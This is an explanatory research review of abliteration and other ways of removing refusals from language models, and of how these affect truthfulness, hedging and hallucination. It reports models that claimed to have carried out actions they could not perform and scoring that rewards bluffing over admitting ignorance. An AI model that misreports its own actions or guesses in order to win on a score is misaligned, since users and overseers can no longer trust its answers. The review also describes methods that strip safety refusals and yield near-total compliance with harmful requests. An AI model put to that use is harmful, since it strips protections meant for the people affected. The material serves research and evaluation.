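MC2 measures the true answers' share of the probability. When it falls, the false answers' share rises, so in one sense the model has shifted towards popular falsehoods. This could happen because chat training had taught the original model to resist familiar misconceptions, partly through the same caution that made it refuse requests. Removing some of that caution would make those misconceptions more probable again.

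But the shift might concern tone more than facts. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, the abliterated models bet on a favourable outcome 7.4 to 12.2 percentage points more often than the originals. They also used fewer words that expressed uncertainty when they had to criticize their own decisions, even though those decisions were only as stable as the originals' when the researchers repeated the task.

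A similar change could lower a TruthfulQA score without any loss of knowledge. Suppose the true answer to a question is "There is no evidence that this happened" and the false one is "The government covered it up". If abliteration makes cautious phrases less likely in general, every true answer that contains one loses probability. The model might still represent the cover-up as false and say so more bluntly if a user asked.

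If this explanation is right, the loss should be smaller on questions where the true and false answers are equally definite, such as the one about watermelon seeds. It should also be smaller when the model writes its own answers and a judge marks only whether they are true. If the loss were no smaller in either case, a real change in what the model asserts would be a more likely explanation.

A combination of causes seems most likely. The fall in scores is too consistent across models to be noise, and careful editing hasn't eliminated it. The models keep most of their general knowledge, so the edit probably doesn't erase facts on a large scale. The remaining explanation is that it changes which statements the model favours when the choice is between a familiar falsehood and a more guarded truth. MC1 and MC2 can't distinguish a change of tone from a change in what the model treats as true,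 because both are based on how the model rates prewritten answers. Telling the two apart requires evidence from the model's activations and from the answers it writes itself.

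## Does abliteration change what a model knows or what it is willing to say?

Abliteration probably changes what a model is willing to say more than what it knows. "Willing" here means how likely the model is to write a statement, given what its activations encode. Abliterated models keep most of their general knowledge, but some state more falsehoods when they write their own answers, and the only two checked for words of doubt used fewer of them. In one narrow task, though, ablating the refusal direction made models much better at reporting a disturbance in their own activations, so the change doesn't always make a model less honest.

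### Comparing a probe with the model's answers

A wrong answer looks the same whether a model has lost a fact or still encodes it but writes something else. Researchers can try to separate the two by taking two measurements on the same statements, before and after abliteration. They train a linear probe to label statements true or false from the model's activations, then test it on statements not used in training. They also record which statements the model favours or writes.

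| Probe accuracy after the edit | Model's answers after the edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Get worse | The edit damaged the model's knowledge |
| Holds | Get worse | The model still encodes what is true, but its answers reflect this less |
| Falls | Stay the same | The probe relied on something the model doesn't need for its answers |
| Holds | Stay the same | The edit had no visible cost on these statements |

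If the probe remains as accurate as before while the model's answers become less accurate, the model seems to have become less honest as well as less truthful, because its statements match its internal representation less closely.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that a model repeats the claim that people use only 10% of their brains if the claim's familiarity outweighs two other readings, one for falsehood and one for caution:

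| Model | Familiarity | Falsehood | Caution | Familiarity minus the other two | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 4 | 3 | −1 | Doesn't repeat the claim |
| Abliterated | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Repeats the claim |

Abliteration lowers only the caution reading. A probe for falsehood gives a reading of 4 both before and after the edit and classifies the claim as false each time, but the edited model still repeats the claim.

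### An unreviewed comparison on TruthfulQA

A study posted to an online forum in July 2026 made this comparison on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The forum's automated filter rejected the post under a rule against text written or edited by a language model. The rejection has no bearing on whether the data are right, but nobody has reviewed the study and the experimenters edited each model only once, so no conclusion should rest on it alone.

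For 790 of the test's questions, the experimenters paired the best true answer with the best false one and checked which one the model gave a higher probability. After abliteration of a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy went from 87.3% to 86.7%, a difference well within chance. The share of pairs in which the model favored the true answer fell from 49.9% to 46.3%, which is unlikely to be chance. Llama 3.1 8B showed a smaller fall, which was statistically significant under only three of the four scoring methods. Gemma 2 9B and Yi 1.5 9B showed no clear fall, and the probe's accuracy stayed about the same in all four models.

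After abliteration, Qwen still appeared to encode which answers were true but to favour them less often. Most of this mismatch was already present in the original model, where the probe was right 87% of the time and the model's own choices were no better than chance. The gap was about 37 points before the edit and 40 after. If the probe does measure what the model represents as true, abliteration slightly widened an existing gap.

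The experimenters also tested whether the shift was only one of style. They measured how the true and false answers differed in length, word frequency, and fluency as scored by another language model. These differences explained at most 3% of the variation between questions, which makes a general drift towards smooth, familiar phrases less likely. The result doesn't fully rule out a change of tone, because they did not separately measure cautious wording.

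### What a steady probe leaves open

We should expect probe accuracy to stay roughly the same after abliteration, even if the edit harms the way a model uses its knowledge. Ablation removes one direction out of thousands, and a probe trained on the edited model can use whatever truth signal remains. Probe accuracy would fall sharply only if the model encoded truth mostly along the refusal direction. The forum study did not measure the cosine between the truth and refusal directions. That measurement might help explain why only two of its four models lost truthfulness.

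A probe can also rely on features that have little effect on the model's answers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true, then used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with the probe, and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

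They then removed groups of features to see which controlled the model's answers. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the answers to between 13% and 27% of the statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap between the first two groups narrowed when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Features high on both lists then changed 12.2% of answers, and those high only for the probe changed 8.5%. Probes are still useful for finding features that affect answers. When the researchers also accounted for how active each feature was, the features they selected changed 17.6% of answers.

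*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) disabled the components of Gemma 2 2B that affected the model's output but not the truthfulness probe. Every answer flipped, while the probe's score moved by only 0.03 from a starting value of almost 42. An edit could therefore plausibly change what a model says without changing what it knows. However, a steady probe score can't show whether that knowledge still influences the answers.

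It is also somewhat unclear what truth probes detect. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested them on four model families, using statements increasingly unlike the models' pre-training text. It concludes that the models' representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to that text. A probe that responded only to familiarity would do badly on TruthfulQA, where false answers are often familiar, so Qwen's 87% must reflect something else. Some of it could come from the cautious wording of many true answers, which a probe can learn to detect.

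The probe result therefore shows only that abliteration did not remove the difference between true and false statements from these models' activations. The stable scores on general knowledge tests, which other researchers measured on other models, are better evidence that the knowledge remains usable, because a model has to use what it knows to choose the right answer.

### Answers in the models' own words

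People rarely ask a model to rate two prepared answers, so the forum experimenters also had three of the models write their own answers to the 790 questions. The experimenters recorded their predictions and scoring rules in advance. A language model checked each answer for false statements without being told which version had written it, and an answer counted as false only if a stronger language model also judged it false.

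| Model | Answers containing a falsehood, original | Answers containing a falsehood, abliterated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B | 18.6% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.5% | 30.8% |

In Qwen, 115 answers changed from truthful to false and 20 changed from false to truthful. The models always wrote their most probable next token, so extra randomness can't explain the increase in false answers. The experimenters had chosen Gemma as the control in advance because its preferences between prepared answers had hardly changed. Its free-form answers did not get worse either.

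In Qwen, the damage grew in this test, although it should have shrunk if only the tone had changed. Much of the increase came from invented details in otherwise correct answers. For example, the original model wrote that the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" has no recorded composer, whereas the abliterated model confidently but wrongly named one. This is an ordinary hallucination, and it closely resembles a case where the model has stopped admitting ignorance.

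The size of the rise is less certain than its direction. A single false detail made an answer count as false, so a model that writes more has more chances to fail. Both judges came from the same model family and agreed imperfectly with human labels, although errors that affect both versions of a model equally would matter less to the comparison. The Gemma result also fits poorly with the lower multiple-choice scores that Wollschläger and colleagues found in Gemma 2 models. A second team would need to repeat the free-form test, with several separate edits of each model, before anyone could treat 12 points as typical.

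### Decisions with nothing to refuse

A task in which knowledge is almost useless can isolate a model's inclinations. Aleksander Fafuła used stock prediction for this purpose in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*. Two original models and their abliterated versions read identical briefings on 60 companies listed on the Warsaw Stock Exchange and predicted whether each share would rise or fall. The models answered each question five times across 18 weeks of briefings, making 21,600 predictions in total without a refusal.

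Weekly share movements are close to a coin toss, and no model showed any skill at predicting them. An edit can't remove knowledge the model never had, so a consistent difference between an original model and its abliterated version must come from something other than lost knowledge.

| Measure | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share of predictions that a stock would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
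| Change in average stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words, original and abliterated | 3.68 and 2.73 | 3.46 and 1.29 |
| Concessions such as "although" per 100 words, original and abliterated | 0.79 and 2.18 | 1.29 and 2.28 |

The market's overall rise during the period can't explain the abliterated models' extra optimism, because both models in each pair read the same evidence. In weeks when the market fell, the gap was still 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

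Fafuła required each model to include a sentence arguing against its own prediction, and counted the words of doubt in that sentence. In Gemma, those words became rarer even though its stated confidence fell. The share of its predictions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. A user judging by Gemma's wording would think it had become more confident, despite the lower numbers.

These results don't directly show whether the edited models became less honest, because Fafuła measured only what they wrote. The effect on the accuracy of their stated confidence is easier to judge, because an honest forecaster should report low confidence where nobody can do better than chance. By that standard, Qwen's statements about its own reliability became less accurate, and Gemma's became very slightly more accurate. A general loss of inhibition should have raised confidence in both models.

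Fafuła predicted the rise in optimism before collecting the data, but the result on uncertainty words is exploratory because he settled the list of words only after the run. He also predicted that abliteration would make very low confidence rarer. The data didn't support this, since all four models almost never reported confidence that low. The experiment covers only one task, in Polish, with the model playing one role, and huihui-ai made both edits. Still, it independently supports the idea that abliteration changes what a model tends to say where lost knowledge can't be the reason.

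### Better reports of injected concepts

Removing refusal could also make a model more honest about some things. The best evidence comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which tested whether a model noticed when a concept was added to its activations. To represent bread, for instance, the researchers subtracted the model's average activations for unrelated words from its activations for "Tell me about bread." They told the model that they would inject a "thought" in half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

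Gemma 3 27B usually said no, even when they had injected something. Ablating the refusal direction changed this considerably:

| Response | Original | Refusal direction ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection when there was one | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Reported it and named the concept correctly | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| Reported an injection when there was none | 0% | 7.3% |

If half the trials contain an injection, the share of correct yes-or-no answers rises from about 55% to 78%. This could count as greater honesty, because the model's statements match its internal state more often. The researchers suggest that chat training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this denial suppresses accurate reports. Removing the denial would bring what the model writes closer to what it encodes, as would removing a refusal that falsely claims ignorance.

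Detections rose by 53 points and false alarms by only 7, whereas both should have risen about equally if ablation had simply made the model say yes more often. The researchers also compared ablating the refusal direction with ablating a random direction of matched size in Gemma and four other models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They estimated detections and false alarms from the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Ablating the refusal direction widened the gap between detections and false alarms in all five models, and the largest increase was 14.6 points in OLMo 3.1 32B and 58.2 in Gemma. Ablating the random direction brought no improvement in most settings, so general disruption doesn't explain the gain. In OLMo, however, the average gain was negligible at the injection strength that worked best in Gemma.

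The ablation left one part of the mechanism largely unchanged, a group of features that make "No" Gemma's default answer to the question. Signs of an injection suppress these features. This is similar to the default of declining in Claude 3.5 Haiku. So removing a refusal direction doesn't necessarily remove every learned habit of giving a negative answer.

The ablated model detected more injections, but when it reported one, it named the right concept only about 38% of the time. In roughly 40% of injection trials, it claimed to notice something but did not name it correctly, up from about 6% in the original model. Some of those responses would combine a true report that something was there with a made-up account of what it was.

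The test is also very artificial. Detecting a disturbance that a researcher has added is different from recognizing that one doesn't know who wrote an obscure novel, and a model could get better at the first and worse at the second. Still, the result rules out the view that removing refusal can only reduce honesty.

### Removing refusals by training instead

Developers can also produce a model without refusals by training it to be "helpful-only", which means teaching it to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse harmful ones. If helpful-only and abliterated models had the same side effects, the loss of refusals itself would be the likely cause. Different side effects would suggest that they came from the method used to produce each model.

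Helpful-only training can affect more than refusals. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had a misalignment score of 7% before any further training, and attributes this to the helpful-only training. Further training on some harmless human data raised misalignment to as much as three times that level. According to the forum study, Khursheed, Sosis and Roger also found that helpful-only fine-tuning harmed behaviour well beyond refusal. But a misalignment score doesn't measure truthfulness, and outside researchers can't abliterate the same model for comparison because GPT-4o's weights are not public.

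Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, compared training and editing on the same two open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They abliterated each model and also trained versions of it to comply with harmful requests, either by imitating examples or by earning rewards. These trained versions are not helpful-only models, because the training favoured harmful compliance in particular. All three methods produced almost complete compliance on the main tests of harmful requests, but their side effects differed greatly:

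| Version | TruthfulQA, Qwen | TruthfulQA, Llama | Treated invented things as real, Qwen | Treated invented things as real, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.9 | 55.0 | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Abliterated | 60.2 | 50.8 | 75.5% | 12.5% |
| Trained with rewards | 60.0 | 45.0 | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| Trained on examples | 45.9 | 41.4 | 96.8% | 98.3% |

The last two columns show results from a test with questions about things that don't exist. Both kinds of training made the models accept almost all of these things as real. Abliteration made Qwen accept more and Llama slightly fewer. This fits the earlier experiments on abstention. The same Llama model still admitted ignorance after ablation, while a different Qwen model did so less often after subtraction. The abliterated Llama had also lost most of its refusals, so losing refusals doesn't necessarily make a model accept invented things.

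The reward-trained models scored well on many other tests, so general damage doesn't explain their behaviour. They had apparently learned to look compliant whatever the request, and even claimed to have carried out actions they couldn't perform. A short round of extra training, which rewarded them for saying when they couldn't do something, cut Llama's acceptance of invented things from 97.0% to 2.0% and Qwen's from 98.8% to 78.8%. Both models still complied with most harmful requests. Admitting limits and refusing harmful requests can therefore be trained separately, at least to some extent.

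The results for the models trained on examples are harder to interpret. The Llama version's score on school-level mathematics fell from 76.9% to 2.4%, while the abliterated version scored 77.0%. The example-trained model's lower truthfulness may be part of this wider damage. Kabir and Tiganj also note that they did not fully match the two training methods' settings or repeat the training, so the results don't show that training on examples always does more harm.

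They found a similar gap between recognizing harmful requests and refusing them. When they asked the models to judge harmful requests instead of answering them, the reward-trained models and the abliterated Llama still identified the requests as violations about as well as the originals did. The abliterated Qwen did somewhat worse, and the models trained on examples did much worse. Restoring the refusal direction brought back much of the refusal behaviour in the abliterated models but had almost no effect on those trained on examples. Abliteration seems to have disabled refusal while leaving intact the rest of what the model needs to refuse.

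Training can also reproduce the improvement in reporting injected concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* trained its five models on about 1,000 pairs of responses. In the version with the most consistent results, the preferred response claimed a functional counterpart to human feelings and the other denied having one. Detection improved in all five models while false alarms stayed near zero. Training the models to sound emotional caused many more false alarms, and training them to sound tentative had no effect. The gain therefore depended on reversing the learned denial, and targeted training did this with fewer false alarms than ablating refusal did in Gemma.

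## Could an edited model hallucinate less, as some makers claim?

An edited model could hallucinate less, but removing its refusals would probably not be the cause. The maker would also have to make the model admit ignorance more often, get more answers right or add fewer unnecessary details. Researchers have made such edits in the laboratory, and some worked, though they usually made the model worse in some other way. One maker's models reportedly combine such an edit with abliteration, but their descriptions include no test of hallucination.

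### The Apollo Raines models

Apollo Raines, a developer in Houston, Texas, edits open-weight models with a proprietary tool called jBlaze. On 30 August 2026 he published a series of models based on Llama 3.1 8B. Featherless, which runs open-weight models for paying customers, describes one of them in *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct Abliterated Anti Hallucination* (2026) as stripped of refusals and less likely to invent things. Its description of another, *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct Anti Hallucination* (2026), calls the model a proof of concept that more readily admits when it doesn't know an answer, and doesn't mention refusals. *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct Abliterated No Hedging* (2026) describes a third model as stripped of hedging, disclaimers and qualifiers as well as refusals.

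According to Featherless, jBlaze changes the weights directly, without further training. Because the tool is proprietary, outsiders can't check its method for selecting what to change. None of the three descriptions includes a test result.

Searches found no model card by Raines for any of the three, so the claims may be in Featherless's words rather than his. A host's description can be a poor guide to what a maker intended. For example, an account called longtermrisk published two related Llama models with "no hallucination" in their names. Featherless's *Llama 3.1 8B target only no hallucination full* (2026) describes one as a general text generator, while Featherless's *Llama 3.1 8B target only no hallucination last third sft epoch3* describes the other as designed to reduce hallucinations.

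The results available for Raines's other models don't fill the gap:

- Featherless' *Llama 3.3 8B Instruct 128K Jbliterated* (2026) reports no genuine refusals on 100 prompts, which measures refusals only.
- Raines's own card for another model, *Sharona B² 7B Jbliterated* on Hugging Face, reports 1,632 correct responses out of 1,635. The questions cover general knowledge and the model's identity, such as its name and creator. The listed topics don't include questions the model should decline, although the card claims that it abstains when it doesn't know.
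- FriendliAI, another hosting company, carries Raines's description of an edited Mistral 7B. He writes there that the original model's limitations, including hallucination, still apply.

In the same description, Raines writes that he deliberately leaves most of his released models at "partial strength". If someone tested one and found no improvement, he could reply that a full-strength version would do better.

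Other makers do publish comparisons. The Hugging Face card for *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-abliterated*, a different edit of the same original model, gives before-and-after scores on five tests. The TruthfulQA score rose by 2.4 points, which, as discussed earlier, could easily be chance. Three of the other four scores fell slightly.

### Three ways to hallucinate less

A model can make fewer false statements by abstaining more, by getting more answers right, or by leaving out details that nobody asked for. Suppose an original model answers 100 questions and, besides its main answers, makes 40 false statements about side details. The figures below are invented:

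| Change | Right answers | Wrong answers | "I don't know" | False side details | All false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| More abstention | 55 | 15 | 30 | 31 | 46 |
| More correct answers | 75 | 15 | 10 | 40 | 55 |
| Fewer details | 60 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

A maker could advertise any of the three changes as less hallucination, but users would notice different effects. The model that abstains more gives five fewer right answers and half as many wrong ones. The model that writes less makes the fewest false statements but is no more likely to answer the user's question correctly. Only the model that gives more correct answers contains more information, or at least makes better use of what it contains.

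The descriptions of Raines's models point to all three. The Anti Hallucination model supposedly abstains more. Featherless' *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct Abliterated Truthful Concise* (2026) describes a less verbose, more accurate version, and Featherless' *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct Refusal First Amplified* (2026) describes one that refuses less and has "amplified" truthfulness. For the model that is both abliterated and less prone to hallucination, Featherless promises "direct, less fabricated responses" without saying which change produces them.

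### Why removing refusals isn't enough

Abliteration makes a model decline to answer less often. It might leave epistemic abstention unchanged, as it did in Aaliyan's test of Llama 3.1 8B, but there is no reason to expect it to make a model say "I don't know" more often.

Abliteration also adds no facts to the model. It can let the model give facts it already had but refused to give, such as how to kill a Python process, and this can make a hallucination rate misleading. Suppose the original model in the example also refused nine harmless questions, and the abliterated model answers all nine correctly. The share of wrong answers falls from 33% (30 of 90) to 30% (30 of 99), although the number of wrong answers is unchanged. If the model instead answers the nine with its usual accuracy, it gives six more right answers and three more wrong ones.

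There is no obvious reason for abliteration to make answers shorter or less detailed. In the unreviewed forum study, the abliterated Qwen model more often added invented details to otherwise correct answers.

The most favourable result for abliteration alone comes from Kabir and Tiganj. Their abliterated version of the same Llama model treated slightly fewer invented things as real than the original did, but this result comes from a single edit, and their abliterated Qwen model did worse than its original on the same test.

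Removing hedging as well should make hallucination worse. Suppose a model writes that an obscure novel "may be by" a certain author, and the guess is wrong. The user at least knows to check. Without the qualifier, the same guess becomes a false statement presented as fact, which is a hallucination, even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed. The harm depends on how well the original model hedges. If it attaches the same disclaimer to right and wrong answers, users can't use the disclaimer to tell them apart, and removing it does little harm.

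### Refusing less while admitting ignorance more

For one model to both refuse less and hallucinate less, it must first encode some difference between questions it can answer and questions it can't. That difference must also affect what the model writes, or strengthening it won't reduce hallucination. Finally, the edit that removes refusals and the edit that strengthens this difference must not undo each other.

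Suppose a model has a "missing knowledge" reading for each question and abstains when the reading is above 4:

| Question | Missing-knowledge reading | Would the model's answer be right? | Abstains above 4 | Abstains above 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| B | 3 | No | No | Yes |
| C | 3.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| D | 6 | No | Yes | Yes |

An edit that strengthens the reading has the same effect as lowering the threshold. With the threshold at 2.8, the model no longer gives a wrong answer to question B, but it also stops giving its right answer to question C. Multiplying every reading or adding a fixed amount to all of them can't avoid this, because question C still has a higher reading than question B. An edit along one direction can make a model abstain more often, but it can't by itself make the model better at separating the questions it would get right from those it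 would get wrong. More abstention will therefore usually mean losing some right answers.

The two edits interfere more when the directions for refusal and abstention overlap more. Ablating refusal would remove about 3% of an added abstention signal at the highest cosine similarity Aaliyan found between the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B, but 62% at the highest Son and colleagues found. Even when the similarity is low, ablation could weaken the added signal's effect by disabling a later step that both refusal and abstention use.

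The reward-trained Llama that Kabir and Tiganj trained further refuses little and admits its limits, so training can produce this combination. Community makers have also trained models to admit their limits. According to its Hugging Face card, Jens Groot's *LLama Trained V3* is a version of Llama 3 8B that learned from altered TruthfulQA examples to say when it doesn't know an answer. A high TruthfulQA score would be weak evidence for that model, because it was trained on the test. Raines used about 8% of Sharona's training examples to teach it to abstain. The August Llama models supposedly gained the same ability from weight edits alone, which is harder to show.

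### Steering a model towards truth

Before abliteration existed, researchers were already trying to make models more truthful by changing their activations. In 2023, inference-time intervention strengthened attention heads, the parts of a layer that pass information between tokens, whose activity seemed to correlate with true answers. In 2024, TruthX used a separate network to learn a "truthful" direction and pushed activations along it.

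Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, tested both methods on Llama 3 8B and found that they raised TruthfulQA accuracy but also made the model comply with more harmful requests. To study this further, they trained a small add-on to give wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, which gave them a "hallucination direction". They then steered the model the opposite way, at increasing strengths, and counted unsafe responses to two standard sets of harmful requests:

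| Strength of steering away from hallucination | TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | Unsafe responses, AdvBench (%) | Unsafe responses, StrongReject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| 4 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 |
| 5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

The useful gains in accuracy came with a collapse in refusals. The original model's accuracy of 14.4% is far below the Llama scores given earlier, so these figures probably aren't comparable with MC1 or MC2. The main results also lack a comparison with a random direction of the same strength, so general disturbance to the model could account for some of the lost refusals.

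Mahmoud and colleagues propose that refusal and hallucination share components. They disabled attention heads one at a time to see which favoured false answers and which favoured refusals, and found that many did both. When they disabled 20 of the shared heads, the model complied with many more harmful requests. However, they identified the refusal heads using 157 harmful prompts on which steering towards truth had already broken the model's refusals. This may have made the overlap look larger than it would be for harmful requests in general.

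If steering a model towards truth also weakens refusal, then makers like Raines who want both effects have compatible goals. The Anti Hallucination model might even refuse less than the original, although Featherless doesn't mention this. Mahmoud and colleagues go further and suggest that heavy-handed safety training suppresses knowledge and so increases hallucination.

But their experiments don't show that removing refusals makes a model more truthful. They report no truthfulness score after disabling the shared heads. A head can contribute to both behaviours through different parts of its output, and ablating a refusal direction removes only one of those parts. Studies that did measure truthfulness after abliteration mostly found that it fell.

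One of their examples also shows the risk of treating an answer as more truthful than a refusal. The original model declined a question about race and crime, while the "truthful" response gave crime rates for several groups, which it attributed to the FBI. Every rate has 44 as the last two digits before the decimal point (3,444.6 and 1,344.9, for instance), which suggests the model made them up.

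Mahmoud and colleagues also separated the two by using a sparse autoencoder to find features specific to refusal, then preventing further training from changing them. When they trained the model this way on common-sense questions, it gave unsafe responses to 0.6% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 9.2% after ordinary training, and answered 82.7% of the common-sense questions correctly. A maker could in principle do the reverse, protecting the features involved in truthfulness while removing refusal. But accuracy on common-sense questions doesn't measure hallucination, so it remains unclear whether this would work.

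### Removing one particular falsehood

A narrower approach is to remove a specific false idea and see whether the model then gives the correct answer. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tried this with Minerva-7B, a model trained from scratch on Italian and English text. They tested 25 facts, each paired with a falsehood, using five phrasings. When the question took the falsehood for granted, as in asking how many people live in "London, capital of France", the model answered as if it were true for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model was wrong about only one to four facts.

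In 25 of the model's 29 errors, Davide and Collovà could still detect the correct name in its activations. They used a Jacobian lens, a calculation that estimates which words an activation is likely to lead the model to write. They then ablated the direction for the false name in those 25 cases and generated the answers again. For comparison, they ablated several other directions:

| Direction ablated | Answers that changed | Answers corrected |
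|---|---|---|
| The false name | 22 of 25 | 11 |
| A random direction | 7 of 25 | 0 |
| An unrelated word | 3 of 25 | 0 |
| The true name | 12 of 25 | 0 |
| A general direction from a truth probe | 3 of 25 | 0 |

Two people judged the results for the false name and the random direction without knowing which was which. The random-direction results show that disturbing the model isn't enough to restore the truth. Ablating the false name restored it in 44% of cases (95% confidence interval roughly 27% to 63%). Three answers got worse because the model stopped answering questions it had previously answered wrongly but informatively.

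This is good evidence that a model sometimes already has the right answer when it states a false one. But the method works only if the editor knows the falsehood in advance. No one can anticipate every mistaken assumption users will make, and permanently removing a name would also spoil true statements that need it. When Davide and Collovà ablated the true name on 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, the name disappeared from 99 of the answers. In one response, the model attributed the Mona Lisa to "an Italian artist named Italian painter". The method also can't help with an invented novel, which has no true author to recover.

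The truth probe result bears more directly on models with "amplified" truthfulness. The probe distinguished true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy at its best layer, but ablating its direction didn't correct any of the model's answers. Amplifying that direction might have done more, but Davide and Collovà didn't try it. A maker who finds a direction that separates true statements from false ones still has to show that changing it alters the model's answers. The study covers one model, and 18 of its 25 cases involved questions with false premises, so other kinds of hallucination may respond differently.

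### The case for a separate edit

The makers' claim is at least possible, because a weight edit can strengthen a direction as well as remove one. Adding abstention directions made Qwen3 4B abstain more, although the model also declined questions it should have answered. Raines's other descriptions suggest he treats these behaviours as separate targets. Featherless' *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct Jbliterated* (2026) lists one edit against refusals and another that makes the model less likely to agree with users' incorrect statements. Featherless' *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct Truthful Skeptical Precise* (2026) describes a model with more "epistemic caution" and doesn't mention abliteration in its summary.

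In Sharona's card, Raines also acknowledges the main danger, which is that ordinary abliteration damages humour, personality and hedging because the refusal direction overlaps with them. His alternative, "jbliteration", uses a Jacobian lens to remove only the component that leads a model to write refusal words. Featherless describes the August models as abliterated and doesn't say whether they use this method.

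The claim is reasonable, but there are two reasons to doubt it. First, in the Minerva study, the Jacobian lens was better than a simpler calculation at detecting the true name, but not at removing the false one. By an automatic count, the lens brought back the true name in 13 of 25 cases and the simpler calculation in 12. Those edits targeted names, not refusals, so the comparison is only suggestive. Second, admissions of ignorance often open with the same words as refusals, so a method that targets those words could suppress both.

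*Model Surgery*, by Wang, Yue and colleagues, edited parameters directly to change behaviours such as toxicity. This supports the general approach but doesn't test whether a model can learn to express uncertainty this way. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, trained Gemma 3 12B to hallucinate less in long answers. It has published selected responses from before and after the training, with the detected hallucinations highlighted, but selected examples can't show how large the change was.

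Of Raines's three models, the one said to admit ignorance more has the most plausible claim, because it only has to become more cautious. It would probably also decline some questions that the original Llama answers correctly. The abliterated version could show the same improvement if removing refusals left the added caution intact, and Aaliyan's results for the same original model suggest this is possible. The version without hedging is the most likely to present guesses as facts. Raines has also published a version with only abliteration, which Featherless' *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct Abliterated* (2026) describes, so a tester could measure each edit's effect separately.

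## Why are such claims hard to verify, and what would a sound test look like?

Claims that an edited model hallucinates less are hard to verify, mainly because the result depends on how the tester counts errors and because published models often differ from their originals in more than the edit. A sound test would run the edited model and its original from matched files, on questions they can and can't answer, and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

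### How one result supports opposite claims

Suppose a tester puts the same 1,000 factual questions to an original model and an edited version. The model has learned the answers to 600 of them and not to the other 400. For simplicity, assume that it is right whenever it answers one of the 600 and wrong whenever it answers one of the 400. The figures are invented:

| Questions | Response | Original model | Edited model |
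|---|---|---|---|
| 600 known | Right answer | 480 | 570 |
| 600 known | Abstains | 120 | 30 |
| 400 unknown | Wrong answer | 120 | 140 |
| 400 unknown | Abstains | 280 | 260 |

The original model gives 600 answers, of which 120 (20.0%) are wrong. The edited model gives 710, of which 140 (19.7%) are wrong, so its maker can claim that it hallucinates less. But the share of all questions that get a wrong answer has risen from 12% to 14%, so a critic can claim that it hallucinates more. Both calculations are correct. The error rate per answer fell because only 20 of the 110 additional answers (18%) were wrong.

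Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The edited model gives 90 more right answers and 20 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The extra wrong answers may be acceptable in a pub quiz but not when checking a legal citation.

### Scores that reward guessing

Most popular tests would give the edited model a higher score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". A typical test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is the better strategy however small *p* is. Scored this way, the original model in the example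 gets 48% and the edited one 57%.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article for general readers, gives a real example from SimpleQA, a test made of short factual questions:

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

o4-mini scored two points higher on accuracy but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. An edit that moved a model from the first row towards the second would look like a slight improvement on an ordinary leaderboard.

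Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who train models to do well on such tests teach them to bluff. Their proof covers only the scoring, and doesn't show how much of the hallucination in real models comes from this incentive. They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with probability *p* of being correct then scores *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points on average, which is above zero only if *p* is above 0.9.

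When these penalties are applied to the invented counts, the winning model depends on the target. With a target of 0.5, a mistake loses one point, and the edited model leads 430 to 360. With a target of 0.9, it trails −690 to −600. The order changes at about 0.82. A maker who chose the target after seeing the results could pick the winner, so the tester has to set it beforehand.

### What AbstentionBench adds

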